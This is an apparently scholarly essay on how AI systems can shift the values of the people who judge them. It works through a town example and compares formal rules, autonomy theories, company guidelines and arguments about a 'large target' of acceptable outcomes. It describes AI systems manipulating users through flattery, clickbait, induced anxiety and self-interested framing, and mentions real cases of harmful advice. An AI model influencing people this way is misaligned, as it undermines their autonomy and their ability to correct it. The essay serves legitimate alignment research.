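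Even with a fixed starting point, the extrapolation requires further choices, such as the order in which simulated people learn facts. Suppose a simulated resident ends up accepting a 50 percent share if they learn about officials' mistakes first, but 30 percent if they learn about computer failures first, even though they eventually learn the same facts. The condition "if we knew more" doesn't specify which order to use. An AI that benefits from a larger share could present officials' mistakes first, and would then be influencing simulated people instead of real ones.

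The best reply is that the AI should act only where the different extrapolations agree. In this example, it could then take up to 30 percent. This removes its freedom to choose the order, but we don't know how much the extrapolations would still agree once they covered many different ways of learning, thinking and growing up together. The effects of growing up together may be especially hard to predict, because small differences early in a society's history can become large ones, and the future depends partly on discoveries nobody has made yet. Far enough ahead, the AI would probably find a wide range of possible values instead of a single answer.

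People would also find it hard to check the result. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach the ideal states of mind that such theories describe, in which case we couldn't ask people in those states what they want. If the AI reported that the residents' extrapolated limit was 55, they couldn't easily tell whether it had extrapolated honestly. Even if they all disagreed with the AI, that wouldn't prove it wrong, since extrapolation is meant to correct their present judgment.

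Choosing the right standard might not stop an AI from moving people away from it, either. Even if Derek's ambition were the correct standard, the AI would still make him hate poetry.

### A veto for every possible judge

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't require choosing a favorite among a person's states of mind. Write EU_θ(π) for the total reward that a person in state θ would expect from policy π. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if

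EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every state of mind θ the person could reach

The AI then picks a policy that meets this condition and is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy meeting the condition is better by the standard of one state of mind and at least as good by the standards of all the others. The combined rule is called ParetoUD.

The rule allows some influence. In one of their examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI could persuade Taylor to do either, and Taylor would then prefer that career to the other. But in every state of mind, Taylor thinks staying undecided is the worst result, so the rule lets the AI encourage either career.

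ParetoUD also has an advantage over rules that count only the judges who actually exist. Turning people into ones who always agree with the AI doesn't help it pass the test, because the AI must also satisfy the people they would have been. The rule also doesn't require comparing how strongly a person feels in different states of mind, since it compares each state of mind only with itself.

In the town, the AI would need a policy that no resident would rate as worse than having no AI, in any state of mind they could reach. This differs from asking what they accept, since a resident who rejects a share of 10 as too small may still prefer it to nothing. But if a scandal could lead one resident to want no AI at all, the AI would have to do nothing, even if the scandal never happened.

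This problem gets worse as AI becomes more persuasive. The more states of mind an AI can bring about, the more possible judges have a veto. An AI that could make a resident believe almost anything could probably make that resident hate any given policy. The rule would then allow only inaction, and it would be strictest for the systems that people most hope will do a lot of good.

The rule also doesn't restrict the means an AI uses. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie drinks too little water, and an AI can get him to drink more by making him anxious about dehydration. Under ParetoUD, the AI should do this to a moderate degree, because Charlie would prefer the result to inaction in every state of mind he could reach. The researchers find it hard to say whether that is acceptable.

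### What each rule gives up

Carroll and colleagues work out the best policy under each rule for several examples, including Bob, Derek, Diana with her AI trainer, and a recommender that can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. At the start of the examples in the table, Bob doesn't believe the conspiracy theories, Derek is ambitious, the user is trusting and Diana is tired.

| Whose judgment counts | Bob | Derek | News or clickbait | Diana |
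|---|---|---|---|---|
| At each moment | Makes him a believer | Leaves him alone | News until the last step, then clickbait | Nudges her |
| At the end | Makes him a believer | Makes him a poet until the last step | News | Nudges her |
| At each moment, without planning ahead | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| At the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait | Leaves her alone |
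| As it would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| At each moment, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her alone |
| Every reachable state of mind | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her alone |

The privileged standard isn't in the table because its results depend on which standard we choose. The initial rule recommends clickbait because it uses only the judgment of the user's initial, trusting self, even though the user later becomes disillusioned.

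Only the last two rules avoid every result that Carroll and colleagues consider bad. Under both, the AI takes the default action, the same as if it did nothing, which in the clickbait example means showing ordinary news. As a result, Diana stays on the couch. Many people would say the AI should nudge her but leave Bob alone. No rule that uses only the numbers can do both, because the numbers are exactly the same in the two cases.

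These are toy examples, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows how people will change and what they will think afterwards. Real designers would know much less, so their choice would be harder. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either limit an AI to actions that are better than inaction by every standard, which may leave it doing very little, or let it do more by deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable, and risk getting that decision wrong. They are cautiously optimistic that an acceptable compromise exists, because people manage to help one another without a theory of whose judgment counts when someone changes. A friend who encouraged Diana to exercise but didn't send Bob conspiracy theories would be relying on what exercise and conspiracy theories do to people, which none of the eight formulas includes.

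## When is a change in what people accept a legitimate one?

Keeping the boundary of acceptable outcomes fixed can also be a failure. When Gallup first polled Americans on marriage between Black and white people, in 1958, 4 percent approved. The share was 20 percent in 1968, a year after the Supreme Court legalized these marriages nationwide, 64 percent in 1997, and 94 percent in 2021, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021). An AI built in 1958 and permanently bound to that year's majority judgment would still treat such marriages as unacceptable.

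Much of this change happened within individuals. In 2021, 91 percent of people aged 50 or over approved. They had all been at least 20 in 1991, when no age group's approval was above 64 percent. Some may have changed only what they tell pollsters, but many must have changed their minds.

It is less clear why we should welcome the change. The Court acted about 30 years before most Americans agreed with it, and some people may simply have got used to the result. Most of us welcome the change because we think the new view is right, however people came to hold it. But the change helped shape the values we are judging it by, and someone who had been talked into a terrible view could defend it in the same way. To avoid this problem, some philosophers look for a standard based on how a change came about.

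### Two residents with the same limit

Ruth and Omar live in a larger town with the same kind of AI. Both used to accept the AI making up to 40 percent of the town's decisions, and both now accept up to 55 percent.

Ruth changed her mind over a series of public meetings. The AI published records of its mistakes as well as its successes, and its critics had as much time to speak as its supporters. Omar went to none of the meetings. He chatted with the AI every evening for six months, mostly about his work and family, and it praised his judgment and agreed with his complaints about officials. It never lied to him or argued for a larger share, but he grew fond of it and his limit rose.

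Most people would probably give Ruth's new limit more weight than Omar's. The limits are the same, so the reason must be how Ruth and Omar reached them.

### Ammann's value change problem

In *The Value Change Problem*, a 2023 series of posts, the AI researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, distinguishes three kinds of value change. People might replace a value, as when they stop eating meat because they have changed their minds about the moral status of animals. They might develop a new value, as when they come to value compassion while still valuing courage. Or they might refine a value, as when they go from thinking honesty means not saying false things to thinking it also rules out misleading people with true ones. A cult could produce any of these changes,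 so the kind of change doesn't determine whether it is legitimate.

One objection is that only shallow values change. If you want a yellow box because you think it contains chocolates, and lose interest when you find it empty, you still like chocolate as much as before. Ruth may likewise have learned a fact and kept her standard, if her limit was 40 percent because she thought nobody could check more decisions than that, and the records convinced her that people could check 55 percent. Ammann replies that this can't explain every change, because people meet situations they had never imagined and can't already have a view about them. Local government by AI is such a situation for most people.

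Ammann judges legitimacy by self-determination, meaning how far people direct the change themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it along the way. In one example, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to it and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that worships it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley's case falls somewhere in between. A recommender system keeps showing Finley jazz videos, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

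Ruth is like Daniel because she chose to go to the meetings and could have left unconvinced. Omar is more like Finley. Although Omar chose every conversation and could have stopped at any time, he was looking for company, not reconsidering how to run the town. He also hadn't noticed the change, so he couldn't easily correct it.

Self-determination is hard to apply as a criterion when people bind their future selves. In a well-known thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will make him 1 percent more willing to murder. He takes it freely, knowing what it does, but then minds the next pill slightly less, and may end up a murderer through a series of free choices. He could sign a contract beforehand that allows only one pill, but then the later Gandhi, who wants another, can't take it. Either way, one of his selves decides for the other, and we can't use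 self-determination to settle which one should.

Being able to stop isn't always an advantage, either. A walker on a rope bridge where it is dangerous to stop halfway might prefer to be committed to crossing. Ammann offers the criterion as a starting point, not a complete account.

The duty not to prevent legitimate change is easier to overlook. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how a precise measure of something we value, such as a student's grades, draws attention away from whatever it leaves out, such as curiosity. Ammann expects AI to strengthen this effect. Someone reading job applications may realize that the firm should want a quality missing from its criteria, but an AI that applies the criteria perfectly will ignore it. In the town, weekly reports on punctuality might keep residents from asking whether the buses go to the right places. Residents would still be free to change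 their standard, but they would have fewer occasions to do so.

### Sour grapes and personal history

Philosophers worried about where preferences come from long before AI. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called preferences that shrink to fit what is available "adaptive preferences", and asked why a society should aim to satisfy wants that its own constraints have shaped. The fox's contentment without grapes is a poor reason to keep them out of reach. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) similarly worries that AI could become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create.

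Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from preferences that people change deliberately or through learning. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the missing option returns. If the town's experienced officials had all retired, a resident might decide that the officials had never been much good, then drop that view as soon as equally able people applied for the jobs. Ruth's limit would probably stay at 55, because the records would still support it.

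By the same test, the growing approval of interracial marriage seems legitimate. Opponents could no longer prevent these marriages after 1967, so they might have come to approve of them only for that reason. But probably few of them would go back to disapproving if a ban became possible again.

The account fits Omar less well, because he hasn't lost an option, unless he has lost friends by spending his evenings with the AI. Reversal is also an unreliable sign, because a thorough enough manipulation might never wear off.

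Historical accounts of autonomy cover more cases. They respond to theories that consider only how a person's wants fit together now. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971, roughly, that people act freely when they want to be moved by the desires that move them. Omar is glad that he trusts the AI, so on this account nothing seems to be wrong. In Alfred Mele's counterexample, a philosopher named Ann works extremely hard because of values she has built up over many years. Another philosopher, Beth, has other interests until her dean has her brainwashed overnight into sharing Ann's values. The next morning, both want to work all day and are glad to have that desire. If Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, autonomy must depend on more than their present wants.

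Under a test John Christman proposed in 1991, a change passes if the person would not have resisted it had they paid attention to how it was happening, provided that nothing impaired their ability to reflect. We could show Omar the transcripts of his conversations with all the praise highlighted. If he felt used, his new limit would fail the test. But he might say that friends are allowed to be nice to each other, and we would have to find out whether the flattery had affected how he read the transcripts.

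An AI that learns only from people's choices can't apply any of these tests. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a ranking of options doesn't show how it came about. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure, and Ruth and Omar would look the same too. The paper argues that AI systems should represent people's reasons as well as their rankings. It suggests, for example, that a new value may be an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one. Ruth can say what her old limit overlooked. Omar may have no such reason, but the AI could give him a good one in seconds, so we would also need to know whether that reason helped change his mind.

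### Preferences about being influenced

Kanwal and Tran, who want people's meta-preferences to limit how an AI may influence them, propose five. The AI tries to improve people's well-being but may use only policies that meet these constraints, an approach they consider more practical than ParetoUD. Applied to the two residents, the constraints give roughly these results:

| Constraint | What it limits | Ruth | Omar |
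|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between a person's wants, goals, commitments and values | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Reflective endorsement | Dissatisfaction with what happened, judged at the end | Probably passes | Probably passes, because he judges after the flattery |
| Bounded influence | Distance from how preferences would otherwise have developed | Depends on the limit | Same as Ruth |
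| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect preferences | Passes | Passes unless the praise misleads him |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options when the AI is unsure what a person wants | Passes if the town can lower the share again | May fail if he stops listening to anyone else |

Only the last two might separate the residents, and only if we add details to Omar's story.

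Bounded influence is the most precise of the five. It compares the AI's policy π with a baseline policy π₀, which might mean doing very little or, in education, acting as a human tutor would. The gap at time t is

Δ(t) = the distance between the expected θₜ under π and the expected θₜ under π₀

The sum of these gaps must stay within a budget B, and no single gap may exceed δ_max. In the town, suppose that residents' limits rise steadily from 40 to 55 over ten years, but would have risen steadily to 45 under the baseline. The gap then grows by one point a year until it reaches 10, and the sum is

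1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55

The result is the same whether the AI used public records or flattery, because the constraint measures only how far preferences have moved.

Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula caps the total distance from the baseline at any moment. This stricter limit would also stop an AI from moving people a long way in small steps, unless someone keeps resetting the baseline to people's current position. A weakness of the formula is that it compares averages. An AI that tossed a coin to decide whether to make Omar love or hate automation could leave his expected limit unchanged, and would then count as having no influence on him.

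Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when existing preferences involve harms such as discrimination or addiction. In 1958, that baseline would have restricted an AI that argued well for interracial marriage as tightly as one that argued against it.

They chose these constraints themselves and don't claim to have found the only correct ones. The town could instead ask its residents which kinds of influence they would accept. Ruth might allow arguments but not compliments, while Omar might accept both.

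### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

AI companies have also started to write rules about influence. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution describing the values and behavior it wants from Claude, which it uses in training (Anthropic, *Claude's new constitution*, 2026). Under *Claude's Constitution*, Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means. These include evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, as well as appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. As a rough test, Claude may be manipulating someone if it wouldn't be comfortable revealing how it is trying to influence them, or if it expects they would be upset to find out. Because Claude talks to so many people, Anthropic also wants it to be wary of promoting its own views.

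This test would catch a hidden campaign. It helps less in Omar's case, because his AI wasn't trying to change his limit and so had nothing to reveal. Other passages apply to him. Anthropic describes flattery as corrosive, wants people to rely on Claude only in ways they would endorse on reflection, and wants those who turn to it for emotional support to have other sources of it.

The first version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind" (quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). Taken literally, this would stop a model from arguing someone out of a conspiracy theory. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI instead wanted its models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda. That version also had a stronger rule against helping with targeted manipulation of political views (quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's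 Model Spec 2.0*).

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. One is human agency, which includes helping users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users can ask for a particular slant, but the model shouldn't infer one just from what it thinks they want to hear. Ruth could therefore ask for the best case for 55 percent, but the AI shouldn't give Omar a one-sided case just because it guesses he would enjoy it. The model should check with users if it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

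Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. OpenAI found overall compliance with its Model Spec of 72 percent for GPT-4o and 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but these figures cover everything in the spec, including tone, so we can learn little from them about influence. The conversations in which Claude told users to leave their partners without first asking what those users cared about took place a month before Anthropic published the new constitution, so we can't judge from them whether it has helped.

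Edelman and colleagues object more generally to written principles. They argue that text alone doesn't settle how principles such as helpfulness and autonomy fit together, so a model has to interpret them afresh in each new situation and may do so inconsistently.

### Who judges the influence?

Both companies appeal to what people would endorse on reflection. But Omar reflects after six months of flattery, and if he decides it was harmless encouragement, that verdict may be another effect of the flattery. The town could give the decision to an ethics board, but the board's members talk to the AI too, and so would the members of any second board that checked the first. The regress objection is that a standard of legitimacy needs judges, and the AI may have influenced them as well.

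AI can influence human judgment without any sinister intent. For example, Anthropic credits several Claude models among the contributors to the constitution, which limits how Claude may influence people.

The objection is most serious if a change is legitimate because people endorse it. Legitimacy then has the same problem as acceptability, because an AI that changes people's views about influence also changes which influence is legitimate.

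The objection also applies to parents, schools and newspapers, which shape the people who later judge them. We still distinguish education from indoctrination, partly because people grow up under different influences and can criticize each other's. This criticism becomes a weaker safeguard if everyone, including the judges, talks to the same AI.

One reply is to use procedural checks that require little moral judgment. An auditor could check the records to find out whether the AI said anything false, whether its critics had equal time and whether it stood to gain from a higher limit. The auditor wouldn't have to decide whether 55 percent is a good limit, so the AI would gain little by changing the auditor's views on local government. But someone has to choose the checks, and the checks will miss some kinds of influence. GPT-4o kept much of its ability to promote conspiracy theories when it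 used mostly accurate claims, and Omar's AI told no lies.

The town could also randomly choose some residents to go without evening chats for six months, then compare their limits with everyone else's. This would measure the chats' influence but not its legitimacy, since a good debate might move people just as far. These residents would be more useful as judges, because they would have been less exposed to the AI. They could read anonymous accounts of changes like Ruth's and Omar's and say which ones they would count as legitimate. If they rejected changes that regular users defended, the AI might have altered the users' standards for legitimate influence as well as their limits.

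Such a comparison group is hard to maintain, because its members still talk to their neighbors. If they pick up half of the AI's effect secondhand, a 20-point effect will look like a 10-point one.

A third reply is to require that people approve of a change both beforehand and afterwards. Before the AI starts, residents would write down which ways of having their minds changed they would accept. A later change would count only if it happened in one of those ways and the residents still endorsed it afterwards. The AI couldn't alter the earlier judgment, and the later one would let people reject a process that had turned out badly. Ruth's change would pass if she had written that she was open to persuasion in a public debate. Omar's would pass only if he had agreed in advance to let compliments win him over, and few people would agree to that.

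This requirement could also block changes we would welcome. Many Americans in 1958 might have said they were open to argument, but fewer would have agreed to let a court overrule them and then wait to get used to the result. If that is how some of them came to approve of interracial marriage, their change of mind would fail the test. The town could treat disputed changes as provisional instead of rejecting them. For example, it could let the AI make 55 percent of the decisions for a trial year while keeping the officials who could take the work back.

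## Does a movable boundary leave AI a larger target of acceptable outcomes?

A trial year protects the town only if residents would still notice that something had gone wrong. The hope that an advanced AI has many acceptable outcomes to aim at seems to require less vigilance. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. Human values are indeterminate, so they don't pick out a single right future.
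2. Many possible outcomes are therefore not definitely wrong.
3. An AI does well enough if it brings about any outcome that isn't definitely wrong.
4. So a capable AI doesn't have to aim precisely.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) cites Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure to support the claim that values are indeterminate. If Berlin is right, any single scoring rule has to weigh them arbitrarily or leave some out. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* describes human moral intuitions as an approximate partial ranking, which puts some outcomes above others and leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose our intuitions place human extinction below three other futures but don't rank those three. Six of the 24 possible rankings then fit our intuitions, and an AI could follow any of them.

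A commenter on *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) argues that there is no perfect set of human values for an AI to adopt, so alignment only has to rule out "a range of horrible results", above all human extinction. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby, whom *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) cites, similarly thought that achieving a goal means keeping many variables within desirable limits, not reaching one target state.

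Wide limits can still leave a small target if many variables must all stay within them. If an AI has a 95 percent chance of keeping each of 20 independent variables within its limits, it has only a 36 percent chance of keeping all 20 within theirs.

Borderline outcomes also count as successes in this argument. In the original town, the target is 60 points wide if an outcome only has to avoid being definitely wrong, but 20 points wide if it has to be definitely acceptable. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) starts from much the same premise but draws a gloomier conclusion, arguing that if human values set no unique and static target, alignment is not well defined.

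### Is value fragile?

Another reason to expect a wide target is that a model might learn what a good life looks like from examples, just as image models learned what faces look like without anybody listing nostrils. A programmer would then not have to write down everything people value and risk forgetting one item, as early warnings about AI often imagined. *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that language models have largely confirmed that this kind of learning works, since they usually grasp what people mean and not just what they literally say. It adds that their alignment is still brittle, because deliberate tricks can defeat it and it sometimes fails without any.

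Basic social rules may also be easy to arrive at. Rules against murder, theft and assault seem natural enough that very different societies, perhaps even alien ones, could develop them. An AI that learned from human writing and worked under human law would probably pick them up. The usual objection is that the rule against murder has never protected animals, so an AI could keep the rule but not apply it to humans.

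Another reason for optimism is that people can correct mistakes. If AI gains influence gradually, its values may not need to be right at the start, as long as people correct them faster than its influence grows. A movable boundary threatens this reason more directly than the others, because people correct only what they still regard as a mistake.

Yudkowsky took the opposite view in *Value is Fragile*, arguing that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human morals reliably and in detail. For example, an AI with every human value except the dislike of repetition could replay one excellent experience until the end of time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs this reasoning in *An even deeper atheism* as a form of Goodhart's law, in which two sets of values that agree about familiar cases diverge under extreme optimization. Carlsmith also cites Katja Grace's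 observation that Yudkowsky's examples involve small differences of quite specific kinds. Most of the examples remove one value completely.

So whether value is fragile depends on what kind of error we have in mind. Suppose an AI's score u′ differs from people's true rating u by at most ε for every possible outcome. Let x′ be the outcome the AI likes best and x* the one people like best. Then

u(x′) ≥ u′(x′) − ε ≥ u′(x*) − ε ≥ u(x*) − 2ε

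If ratings run from 0 to 100 and the AI's score is never more than 2 points off, even extreme optimization leaves people at most 4 points below the best available outcome. This guarantee fails if the score leaves out a value, because the score is then badly wrong wherever that value matters. The damage also depends on how the AI uses its score. A maximizer will find the worst errors, while a quantilizer, or an AI that people can still correct, may not.

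A change of judges is another kind of error. If the new judges' rating of every outcome is within δ of the old judges' rating, an AI that aims at the old standard loses at most 2(ε + δ) by the new one. An AI that aims equally accurately at the new standard has the same guarantee by the old one. When δ is small, it hardly matters whose standard the AI uses. But Bob's rating of conspiracy theories rises from −100 to +100 when he becomes a believer, so δ is at least 200 and the guarantee is useless. (All this assumes that we can put both ratings on one scale, which is doubtful for Bob.)

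Carlsmith notes that the reasoning behind fragility may also apply to humans. Other people's values differ from ours, and our own may change when we read a book or fall in love. Someone who thought any such difference would ruin the future would trust only their present self with it. Carlsmith doesn't recommend this, and thinks many people would produce futures far better than one full of paperclips. Defenders of the large target can agree, and add that if people with somewhat different values can live with each other's futures, people judging before and after an AI's influence probably can too. That reply works only if the AI has changed people a little.

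### Four ways to measure the target

Suppose the town never ends its trial. At the start, a majority accepts any share from 0 to 40 percent. Over 20 years, the experienced officials retire, people forget how to do without the AI, and a majority comes to accept any share from 45 to 95 percent. They consider lower shares reckless because they can't imagine who else would run the buses. Großmann calls this "performative target shift" and gives a similar example, in which regular contact with AI gradually makes people more accepting of AI agency.

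If both ends of the accepted range rise steadily, the majority accepts 22.5 to 67.5 percent in year ten. We can then measure the size of the target, in percentage points, in four ways:

| Outcomes that count | Start | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the original majority accepts | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Those the current majority accepts | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Those either majority accepts | 40 | 67.5 | 90 |
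| Those both majorities accept | 40 | 17.5 | 0 |

By the current majority's standard, the target has grown by a quarter. An AI that chose a share at random would now satisfy the majority 50 percent of the time, up from 40 percent. But the AI chooses no better than before, and none of the outcomes that now count as successes would have counted at the start.

When another set of judges is added, the set of outcomes that somebody accepts grows or stays the same, and the set that everybody accepts shrinks or stays the same. This is why the last two rows of the table never move in the same direction. The more kinds of judges an AI can produce, the easier its task looks by the "either" standard and the harder it looks by the "both" standard.

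AI's influence on the judges makes the target larger only if we count whatever the current majority accepts, or whatever either the old or the new majority accepts. Both choices are hard to defend. In a 2020 article for DeepMind, Iason Gabriel warns against aligning AI with people's existing preferences, because poverty and discrimination can lead people to want only what they think they can get, which Elster calls adaptive preferences. The town's new majority may have adapted to its dependence in the same way. Counting what either majority accepts is worse, because any practice that a past majority endorsed, including slavery, would then be acceptable forever.

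Defenders of the new majority can reasonably say that the comparison is unfair, because a share of 20 percent meant something different when the town had officials who could do the other 80 percent. If we described the town of year 20 to the original residents, they might also refuse 20 percent there and accept 45 to 60 as the least bad option. The two majorities would then agree about 15 points of the range, and part of the shift would come from changed circumstances rather than changed standards. But the original residents would still object to how the town reached that point, because the outcomes they preferred are no longer available.

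Percentage points may also be a poor unit for measuring the target. Suppose the town hands over its least important decisions first, so that the first x percent of decisions account for only x²/100 percent of the total importance. The original range then covers 16 percent of the total importance and the new range covers 70 percent, more than four times as much. A different unit could make the target shrink instead, but changing the unit cannot make two separate ranges overlap.

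### Outcomes that no judge would accept

Even a very persuasive AI may be unable to make people accept some outcomes. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* treats human moral intuitions as evolved, and reports that they clearly rule out an AI killing everyone. If people would reject certain outcomes however the AI shaped their judgment, those outcomes would stay forbidden no matter how much the boundary moved elsewhere.

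This is a serious reply, and it may well be true of AI systems that can only talk to people. But the fact that everyone rejects an outcome today wouldn't establish it. Hardly any Americans approved of interracial marriage in 1958, and that near-unanimity disappeared within a lifetime, even without AI. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* also points out that some people, such as certain eco-extremists, already want humanity to die out. They are too few to matter under majority rule, but they show that a human mind can hold this view, so the core depends partly on how many people an AI could persuade to share it.

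People can also keep rejecting an outcome by name while changing what the name covers, as they did with "death" when brain death became a criterion for it. A town that would never accept killing might come to accept switching off life support whenever the AI advises it, without calling it killing.

Even a solid core may protect very little. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a rich, free and peaceful future in which nearly everyone is happy, then lists ways it could still go badly wrong. Its inhabitants might, for instance, own digital minds that deserve rights or have engineered themselves to be content with very little, and everyone could still approve of such a world.

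Their toy model shows how one flaw could do so much damage. It treats the value of a future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average product is about 0.03, and three quarters of futures score below 0.034. If the factors are added instead of multiplied, a single flaw does much less harm.

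Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how easily we could achieve at least half the value of the best feasible future. An outcome can be acceptable without being nearly that good, so their work doesn't refute the large-target argument. Their formal analysis also sets aside views on which some futures can't be compared, and the large-target argument starts from those views.

A narrow target can still be hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are everywhere because engineers aimed at that target. But engineers can tell when a design has failed because it doesn't fly, however used to it they are. In the town, a bad outcome can come to count as acceptable just because people get used to it.

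### Legitimate changes and unclear margins

Perhaps the new majority should decide which outcomes are acceptable. If the residents moved from 0–40 to 45–95 through open debate and good evidence, insisting on the old range would be like holding Americans to the majority view of 1958. Even Yudkowsky doesn't want to freeze human values. In *Value is Fragile*, he welcomes a future of strange beings with incomprehensible aims, provided it descends from human morals, including our standards for what counts as moral improvement.

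If we accept the legitimacy reply, the new target is 50 points wide, but the AI also has to bring people to accept the outcome in a legitimate way. That condition is easy to miss. Suppose the AI could bring the town to accept a 70 percent share in ten ways, of which two are legitimate. Someone who looks only at the share will count ten successes instead of two. The condition is probably not met in the town as described, where people came to accept more because they had forgotten how to manage without the AI.

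Even if human values are vague only near the boundary of acceptable outcomes, an AI can't necessarily avoid the problem by staying well inside it, because a sharp boundary can still move. A resident could have a sharp limit of 40 percent this year and an equally sharp limit of 95 percent in 20 years. If values are vague only at the margin, that also weakens the case for a large target, since indeterminacy then adds only a few borderline outcomes to it.

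Staying well inside the boundary protects against small errors and against judges who become a little stricter, but not against a shift as large as the town's. All five residents accepted a share of 15 percent at the start, but the later majority would tolerate nothing below 45 percent.

### When nobody is left to object

At the extreme, an AI could make every resident agree with whatever it does. The majority would then accept any share from 0 to 100 percent, so the AI could not choose an unacceptable one. By the current judges' standard, this town would be as safe as possible.

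The AI could also leave nobody alive to judge the outcome. If an outcome is acceptable as long as nobody rejects it, then every outcome in which humanity dies out is acceptable, because nobody is there to reject it. If at least one living person has to endorse the outcome, none of these outcomes is acceptable. The two definitions give similar answers when people are alive to judge. The people alive before the AI acted would have rejected extinction under either definition, which is a strong reason to let their judgment count.

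Yudkowsky feared a case between these two, in which minds survive but lose the values that would have led them to object. *Value is Fragile* warns that if those values disappear, "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back". People usually want to fix an ordinary mistake, but nobody would want to fix this one, so the optimists' hope that people will correct AI as they go would fail.

### Where the argument holds

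Whether the large-target argument is reassuring depends on what makes an outcome acceptable. For the town in year 20, the main views give these results:

| What makes an outcome acceptable | Size of the target | Does the argument reassure? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that don't depend on anyone's attitude | Whatever the facts allow | Only if the facts are permissive and people can still recognize them |
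| The original judges' responses | 40 | Yes, if the AI keeps aiming at their standard |
| The responses of whoever is there at the time | 50 | No, because changing people can make almost any outcome qualify |
| Current responses, if people reached them legitimately | 50 if they did | Only if the AI also gets the process right |
| The agreement of old and new judges | 0 | No, because there is nothing left to aim at |

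An ideal observer's standard is as fixed as the original judges', although it may allow a quite different range of outcomes. Realists may also reject the argument's first premise and hold that there is one right share, even if nobody knows it.

The argument is therefore strongest under a standard that the AI's influence can't change. But then that influence doesn't make the target larger, and it makes the target easier to miss if the AI learns what is acceptable from people's current approval. An AI that took 70 percent in year 20 would please the majority but be 30 points outside the original range.

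To be safe, a town that couldn't decide between these views could allow only shares that both the original and the current majority accept. In year ten, those shares would range from 22.5 to 40 percent, which is still fairly wide. But the range shrinks by 2.25 points a year and disappears late in year 18. After that, any share the town chose would be unacceptable to one majority or the other.
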